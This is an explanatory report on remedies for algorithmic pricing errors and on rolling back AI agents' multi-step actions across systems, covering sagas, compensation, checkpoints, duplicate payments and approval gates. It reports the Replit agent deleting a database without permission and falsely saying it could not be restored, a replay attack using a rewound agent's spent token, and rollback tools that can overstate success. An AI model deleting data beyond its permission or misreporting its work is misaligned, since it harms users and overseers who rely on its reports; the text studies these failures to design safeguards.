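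Since then, the exchanges have relied more on prevention. Price bands block trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, with a limit that is typically 5% for large companies. Under rules that the exchanges made permanent in 2022, they generally don't cancel trades within the bands during normal hours, so the dealer can be more certain that her sale will stand. The bands protect less well against a program that buys steadily, because its own purchases raise the average and therefore the bands.

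### When a shop charges too little

Reliance is also an issue when a shop's algorithm sets a price too low. Suppose it lists a $1,200 laptop at $120 and 5,000 people order one. Under English and American contract law, the listing is usually an invitation to order, not a binding offer. Many shops' terms delay acceptance until dispatch, so the shop can cancel the orders before then and refund the buyers.

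After acceptance, the shop normally has to honour the price unless the buyer knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. A buyer who paid $120 for a laptop would have trouble claiming that she suspected nothing, but one who paid $1,080 could reasonably have thought it was on sale. American courts may also release a seller if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Consumer protection law may give buyers further rights.

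This test is harder to apply when software makes the deal. In 2017, a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled that the reversal broke Quoine's contract. Because the program could not know that the price was a mistake, the court considered what its programmer had known. A shopping agent that chooses what to buy would complicate this further, because neither its maker nor its user may have thought about laptops at all.

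Some laws specify how much buyers are owed when the price at the till is wrong. In Michigan, a shopper whose scanned price is higher than the displayed price can claim the difference plus a bonus of ten times the difference, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $5. If the label says $4 and the till charges $4.30, she gets 30 cents plus $3. The label establishes the right price, but there is no comparable reference when an algorithm gives every customer a different price.

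### A notice without a remedy

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. Businesses that set individual prices with an algorithm using personal data must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Each violation can carry a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted*.

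A shop that displays this notice has met its duty to disclose, even if it charges one customer $42 for a blender that her neighbour can buy for $36. The customer can shop elsewhere, but the notice doesn't show her the neighbour's price or the data used to set hers, and it doesn't entitle her to pay $36. If the shop leaves out the notice, the state can seek a penalty, but a breach of the duty to disclose doesn't establish that $42 was too much.

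The National Retail Federation challenged New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act as a violation of free speech. A federal judge ruled for the state in October 2025 (Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). The federation appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending. The chamber supports the retailers, and EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law.

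The notice may not cover a price that varies at random. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two other groups published tests in which nearly 400 volunteers shopped for identical baskets on the grocery delivery service Instacart, at the same stores and times. About 74% of items had at least two prices, and an item's highest price was up to 23% above its lowest, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). Consumer Reports estimated that the differences could cost a family of four up to $1,200 a year.

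Instacart called the differences negligible and said they came from randomised price tests. If so, personal data may not have determined the price, although the company could have used a device's identity to assign customers to test groups. The annual estimate also depends on how the tests worked. A family's high and low prices would tend to cancel out over a year if Instacart drew a new price at random for each purchase, but not if it kept the family in the expensive group.

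Instacart ended the tests within days of the report, amid a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Ending them protected later shoppers but didn't repay anyone who bought during the tests. A refund would also require deciding which price was correct. If three customers paid $4.00, $4.40 and $4.80 for the same crackers, Instacart could refund $1.20 in total by using the lowest price as the standard, or 40 cents by using the middle one.

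### Bans and restitution

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop most businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices. It exempts insurers, lets banks assess a borrower's credit, and permits some loyalty discounts. A first violation could cost a business up to $5,000 plus restitution to customers, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign the bill and lawmakers removed customers' right to sue.

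Unlike a notice, restitution could give customers money back, but the state would still have to decide on a standard price. Grocery stores object that the bill is too unclear for them to keep offering loyalty programmes. If they ended those programmes, some customers would pay more under the ban.

New Jersey also enacted a ban in July 2026, which its governor presented as a way to make groceries more affordable, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). New York City's council has approved one too, as Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports.

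These bans may face stronger free-speech challenges after a ruling on 29 September 2026 about another New York law, which restricts software that recommends rents. A federal judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech and temporarily blocked part of the law, though she called the decision a "close call". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) counts the One Fair Price Act among the laws most vulnerable to this reasoning. The ruling is preliminary and concerns recommendations to landlords, so it doesn't settle whether a state can ban personalised prices themselves.

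### When Colorado treats a price as an adverse outcome

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 offers some customers a human review of a price, within the limits described earlier. Under the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed, a price counts as an adverse outcome only if all of the following apply:

- It concerns one of the listed areas, such as housing, lending or education.
- An automated system that processes personal data materially influenced it.
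- It is materially less favourable than the terms offered to people in a similar situation.
- The difference is reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter the person's access to the service.

Suppose a lender offers two similar borrowers $20,000 over five years, one at 7% interest (about $396 a month) and the other at 9% (about $415). The second borrower pays roughly $1,150 more over the life of the loan, but the lender could argue that an extra $19 a month doesn't limit her access to credit. At 30%, she would pay about $647 a month and have a much better case that the price effectively denies her the loan.

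To make that case, she needs to know what similar borrowers received, and the statute doesn't expressly require the lender to tell her. A reviewer has authority to change her rate, but the statute doesn't set the new rate or require a refund of interest already paid. Like the Denver rental applicant, she may get further by correcting a factual error in her data, such as her income.

The law doesn't cover groceries, kettles or most other ordinary purchases, so neither the Instacart shoppers nor the appliance shop's customers could use it. It also leaves out many mistakes that affect everyone equally. If faulty software adds $200 to every apartment's rent, no applicant gets worse terms than a similar applicant, so the price provision probably gives none of them a review.

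## Undoing multi-step work in business systems

The appliance shop can refund its customers from its own records. It has much less control when an AI agent's work runs through several companies' systems and fails halfway. Suppose a hotel orders 200 kettles, which the shop has to buy from a new wholesaler. The shop's purchasing agent takes four steps:

1. It creates a supplier record in the shop's accounts.
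2. It reserves 200 kettles in the wholesaler's stock system.
3. It emails the hotel that the kettles will arrive on Thursday.
4. It tries to book a delivery, but the haulage company has no lorry free and the booking fails.

By then, the first three steps have taken effect. The hotel expects kettles that nobody will deliver, and the wholesaler is holding stock it could sell to someone else.

### Why a database can cancel and four companies can't

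If all four steps were entries in one database, the shop could group them in a transaction, a set of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. If the fourth entry fails, the program cancels the transaction, and the database discards the first three entries and restores the old values from information it has kept. The database usually also hides the changes from other users until the program commits the transaction, making them permanent, so nobody else relies on changes that may be undone.

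No single database covers the kettle order. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on making groups of agents reliable, contrasts a database transaction with an agent's task. A transaction's writes all go to one storage engine, which can undo them. An agent may edit files, add rows to a database and call a web service in one task, and each of these handles earlier versions differently, if it keeps them at all. The shop's accounts software can't cancel a reservation at the wholesaler, and neither company can take back the email.

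Separate systems can commit together using two-phase commit. A coordinator asks each system whether it is ready, and any system that answers yes must hold its change open until the coordinator tells it to finish or cancel. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that this gives stronger consistency but takes more coordination and can leave participants blocked. If the coordinator crashed before sending its final instruction, the wholesaler would have 200 kettles that it could neither sell nor release. Few wholesalers would give a customer's software that power over their stock, and the hotel's inbox can't hold an email as pending until the other systems are ready.

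### The kettle order as a saga

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for work that takes too long for a single transaction. A saga divides the work into smaller transactions that commit one at a time, and pairs each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything finished so far, starting with the most recent. With T for a step and C for its compensation, the kettle order becomes

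T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ (fails), C₃, C₂, C₁

| Step | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: create the supplier record | C₁: mark the record inactive | An inactive record |
| T₂: reserve 200 kettles | C₂: release the reservation | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
| T₃: email the hotel | C₃: send a correction | A customer who has read both emails |
| T₄: book the delivery | None, because the booking failed | Nothing |

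The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The shop's software may need the wholesaler's account number from the supplier record to release the kettles. If the software deactivated that record first, it might be unable to contact the wholesaler.

Unlike a database transaction, a saga lets others see unfinished work. While the agent held the kettles, the wholesaler may have told another shop that it had none left, and no compensating step undoes the effect on that shop.

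The agent could also have ordered its steps better. If it had tried to book the delivery before writing to the hotel, the failed booking would have left no email to correct. Steps that are hard to compensate for should come as late as possible, so that fewer later steps can fail.

### When a compensating step fails

Suppose the wholesaler's system is down when the shop tries to release the kettles. The shop can try again later, but if the release keeps failing, someone has to telephone the wholesaler. Until then, the order is only partly undone, and the shop's records need to show that. If each of the three compensating steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 30 of every 1,000 failed orders would need a person to finish undoing them. Retries can fix brief faults, but they don't help if the kettles are already on a lorry.

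A request that gets no answer is harder to deal with, because the shop can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. If the wholesaler reserved the kettles but its reply was lost, a second request could reserve another 200.

A unique key prevents a retry from repeating a step. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates and saves a key unique to that order and step, such as "order 7731, reserve". It sends the same key with every attempt. The wholesaler stores the key with its answer. If it receives the key again, it returns the stored answer without reserving more stock. Compensating steps need keys too, since repeating a refund can be as costly as repeating a payment. The method works only if the wholesaler checks the keys and keeps them for longer than the shop keeps trying.

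*Tracking State Footprints* proposes a further identifier for the whole task, which every system involved would record. To cancel the task, the controlling software would use this identifier to find each change, then reverse it by restoring a snapshot where the system keeps versions, or by taking a compensating action where it doesn't. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open how much of a task to cancel and when the agent should repair its work instead. For the kettles, repair is probably better. If a lorry is free on Friday, booking it and writing to the hotel again costs less than undoing the whole order.

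### Planning a recovery or reading it from a log

Business software usually follows a fixed sequence of steps, so a programmer can write the compensations in advance. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) deal with this in different ways.

SagaLLM relies heavily on planning. In Chang and Geng's travel example, language models draft a round trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the user approves it. The software then makes five bookings, each with a cancellation prepared. It records which bookings depend on which, so that if a flight falls through, it can work out which hotels and trains to cancel, then replan that part of the trip.

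SagaLLM stores planning constraints outside the language model and gives them to small checking agents. One of its experiments shows why this is useful. Four language models had to plan a Thanksgiving dinner for 6 p.m. and then adjust the plan when one guest's flight was three hours late. Claude 3.7's first plan was workable, but its revised plan left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled all of this out. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The test also involved rescheduling, so it provides little evidence about undoing real bookings.

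Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, rely on a log instead. Their software records every tool call and whether it succeeded. After an error, it proceeds as follows:

1. It repeats the call if the fault looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it goes back through the log and runs a compensating call for each completed step, latest first.
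4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, so the agent can decide what to do next.

The log gives the order for undoing the steps, so the agent doesn't have to plan the recovery. But the software still needs each action paired with the one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". Developers can specify these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. Otherwise a language model chooses them, as it did in most of the experiments.

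The researchers gave each system tasks with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and ran each task three times. The table lists the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model, and then with the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | Plain agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly, so a retry works | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
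| A machine breaks down for good | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

RAC did best overall, but its advantage over a plain agent with recovery instructions disappeared with the stronger model. The flight task is the closest to the kettle order, because the system has to reverse several completed steps. RAC failed all three runs of that task with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results with GPT-5.4 to details the model invented in its output. They didn't report results for the flight task with hand-written compensation pairs, which would have helped show whether the pairs were the problem. Three runs per task are also too few for firm conclusions.

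The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution. Perera and colleagues couldn't get its published code to work, so they tested a version they had repaired. On one planning task, that version took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. A plain agent used about as much time and as many tokens as RAC, and all three succeeded every time, so RAC's savings are relative to SagaLLM's elaborate planning. In an extra test without spending limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up.

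A system can also have a high success rate while doing very little. In simulated customer service for a telephone company, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but handing the customer to a human agent also counted as a success if the system left no side effects. SagaLLM completed only 2% of these tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

RAC has two weaknesses that would affect the shop. The first is that it assumes a step had no side effects if it finds no compensating tool for it. Because there is no tool for unsending an email, RAC might skip the message to the hotel, report a complete rollback and leave the hotel waiting on Thursday. Perera and colleagues chose this assumption because raising an error for every tool without an inverse would interrupt harmless work, such as printing text to a screen. A safer default is to report such steps to a person unless someone has marked the tool as harmless.

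The other weakness concerns failed compensations. The published procedure ends the rollback at the first one and sends the user an error report. If the release of the kettles fails, stopping there is sensible, because staff still need the active supplier record to fix the problem. But if the correction email fails first, the procedure stops before it releases the kettles, even though the two steps are independent.

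### Rewinding the agent together with its files

After some failures, an agent needs to go back to a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state, and try again. The state to save includes both the agent's context (the instructions, results and conclusions it is working from) and its environment, such as the files it has changed.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what went wrong. The software then restores both to that checkpoint and adds the note.

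They tested this on 82 engineering tasks. With GPT-5.4, an agent that could only carry on from its current state completed 62.2% of them, and the same agent with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. They then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |
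| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

The last row is the most useful for a business. When an agent's memory was rolled back but its files were not, its memory no longer matched the files, and it did much worse than an agent that couldn't roll back at all.

In one task, an agent had to repair astronomy software without changing six deliberately broken test files. The agent repaired the software, then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the files. A version that couldn't rewind tried to recreate the files but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. A version that restarted from the beginning after each failure recovered the files but lost its repairs every time, and failed in all 26 restarts. AgentRewind went back to just before the faulty command, kept the repairs and finished the task.

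The gain may be smaller in other settings. Zhuang and colleagues built the set of 82 tasks themselves, partly around operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. After each failed attempt, the agent also received feedback on the first requirement it had missed, which business agents often don't get. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

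After a rewind, only some of what the agent learned is still true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps lasting knowledge in a separate memory and drops claims about the current state. In the kettle example, "the wholesaler requires a tax number" stays useful, but "the supplier record exists" is false if the software has removed the record. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

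This division assumes that the environment has also returned to its earlier state. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the shop rewound its agent to the start of the order, the wholesaler would still be holding 200 kettles. The agent would need to keep a record of the reservation, or check with the wholesaler before making another.

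### Paying twice after a reset

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can repeat a payment after losing its record of the first one. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and completes the transfer. It then contacts a service that Bob controls, which sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software restores the last checkpoint, from before the transfer, and the agent sends the $500 again with a new reference number. Because the reference numbers differ, the bank accepts the second payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

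The bank checked for duplicates, but its check relies on the sender repeating exactly the same request. Ordinary programs can do this reliably. A language model may write a slightly different request each time, even at settings meant to make its output repeatable, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In the researchers' simulation, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The researchers used one model and a mock bank, and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

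A reset can also bring back permission that someone has already used. For example, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a single-use token for it. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it still had the token and tells it to delete Bob's data. In tests, this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server also kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

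Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems, including duplicate emails and charges, with all 12 agent products and frameworks they examined. None of the 12 guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. Google warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit that a rewind doesn't undo outside effects.

The shop's simplest protection is to have ordinary software create the key from the order number and the step, and store it where a rewind can't change it. A restored agent would then send the old key with its second reservation, and the wholesaler would return its first answer. This protection becomes unreliable if the agent acts differently after the reset, for example by splitting the order into two reservations of 100.

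ACRFence, a proposed defence for such cases, records each irreversible call. After a reset, a second language model compares new calls with the recorded ones. If a payment's amount and recipient match an earlier call, the software returns the earlier reply to the agent instead of paying again. If the recipient is different, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but haven't tested this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. It might, for example, mistake a second genuine payment of $500 to Bob for a repeat of the first.

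### What the figure of 27 in 435 counts

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 (about 6%) included any way to roll something back, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

The 27 works cover three abilities: restoring the agent's own stored facts, compensating for a partly finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey doesn't give a separate total for each, but it suggests that the last is the rarest, so far fewer than 27 of the works might help with the kettle order.

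The count is also imprecise. When a second person classified 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, the two people agreed that 11 had rollback and disagreed about another 8. Ding and colleagues therefore treat 27 as an estimate, and argue that even a count several times higher would leave rollback far behind retrieval. That conclusion is fair for this collection of research, but the count doesn't measure how many commercial systems can undo their work. Many of the 435 works are about memory, so they wouldn't be expected to include a method for cancelling a delivery.

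### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, posted on X that the agent had deleted a database without permission. He quoted its output, which described the deletion as "a catastrophic error in judgment".

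In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis explained that saved checkpoints had made it possible to reverse the deletion. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by having the agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about restoring data.

The two accounts are compatible. Lemkin lost the database and had reason to think it was gone for good, although it could be restored. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand or given up. A language model's answer about whether a backup exists is unreliable, so the screen should show the available restore points directly from the software that stores them.

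The remedy Purvis described concerns the false answer, not the deletion. Telling the agent not to delete anything is also weak protection if its account still has permission to delete, as the discussion of revocation explained.

Commercial products now offer similar functions for whole companies. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. It covers environments that Rubrik's software already monitors. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, warned IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. The feature could therefore restore the shop's supplier record, but it wouldn't release the kettles or correct the email.

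### Holding actions back

Since outside effects are so hard to undo, it often makes more sense to delay them until the rest of the work has succeeded. This is staged execution. For the kettle order, it could work like this:

1. The agent drafts all four steps without carrying out any of them.
2. Ordinary software checks the draft against the shop's rules and asks the wholesaler and the haulier what is available.
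3. The agent takes the steps that are easy to cancel: the supplier record, the reservation and the delivery booking.
4. The order waits for a person's approval or for a fixed period.
5. The software sends the email to the hotel.

In the original case, the draft would have failed at the second stage because no lorry was free on Thursday, so there would have been nothing to undo.

Drafting the whole order also gives a reviewer more to judge. Tallam argues that ordinary permission software checks one request at a time, so it can miss a series of permitted actions that together cause harm. A reviewer who sees only "create supplier" has little reason to object, but might notice from the full order that the agent is about to buy 200 kettles from a company nobody at the shop knows.

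However, the draft can go out of date. If the reviewer takes two hours to approve it, the wholesaler may have raised its price by then, so the software has to repeat its checks just before the final steps. Reserving stock during the wait also keeps it from other customers, and a wholesaler may start charging a shop that often cancels.

The fourth stage can use either an approval gate or a delay window, during which staff can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Suppose the shop's agent handles 300 orders a day, each with four steps.

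| Control | Staff time per day | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step, at 20 seconds each | 6 hours 40 minutes | Nothing happens |
| Approve each order once, at 40 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | Nothing happens |
| Approve only the 30 riskiest orders, at 2 minutes each | 1 hour | The 30 orders wait and the rest go ahead |
| Hold every order for 30 minutes | None, apart from monitoring | Every order goes ahead |

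Approving every step takes the most time and, at 1,200 requests a day, makes the reflex approvals described earlier more likely. Approving each order once is better. Reviewing only the riskiest orders leaves two minutes for each, enough to check a new supplier's bank details, but reviewers won't catch a mistake in the other 270.

A delay window avoids these requests, but only if a person or a monitoring program notices the mistake in time. Thirty minutes is long enough for software to catch a duplicate order, but too short if nobody notices the mistake until the hotel complains on Thursday. A longer window catches more mistakes but can delay the work. If the haulier stops taking next-day bookings at 2 p.m., a four-hour hold would delay every order placed between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. by a day.

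Overnight, an approval gate holds up legitimate orders until morning, while a delay window lets bad orders through because nobody is awake to cancel them. The shop could use a delay for routine emails and small orders, and require approval for new suppliers and large payments.

Some companies have accepted slower work so that a person can check what an agent does. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, told IT Brew about a client whose agent arranges sales meetings. The client wanted speed but agreed to a confirmation screen because the agent might invite the wrong person. For a cleaning company, Combs added a second agent that puts new job records in a temporary holding area and notifies an employee, who can reverse a duplicate or overwritten record before it affects anyone's pay. Combs was describing his own projects and gave no figures on how many mistakes the checks caught.

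Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents organise the work and leave critical changes to ordinary scripts. A script performs known steps, records what it changed, and can write an "undo file" containing the original values or the exact reverse operation. The shop could use a script to create supplier records, so that staff could undo T₁ without asking a model how to do it. The undo file couldn't reverse changes in the wholesaler's stock system. For those, the shop depends on whatever cancellation terms it agreed before the agent placed the order.
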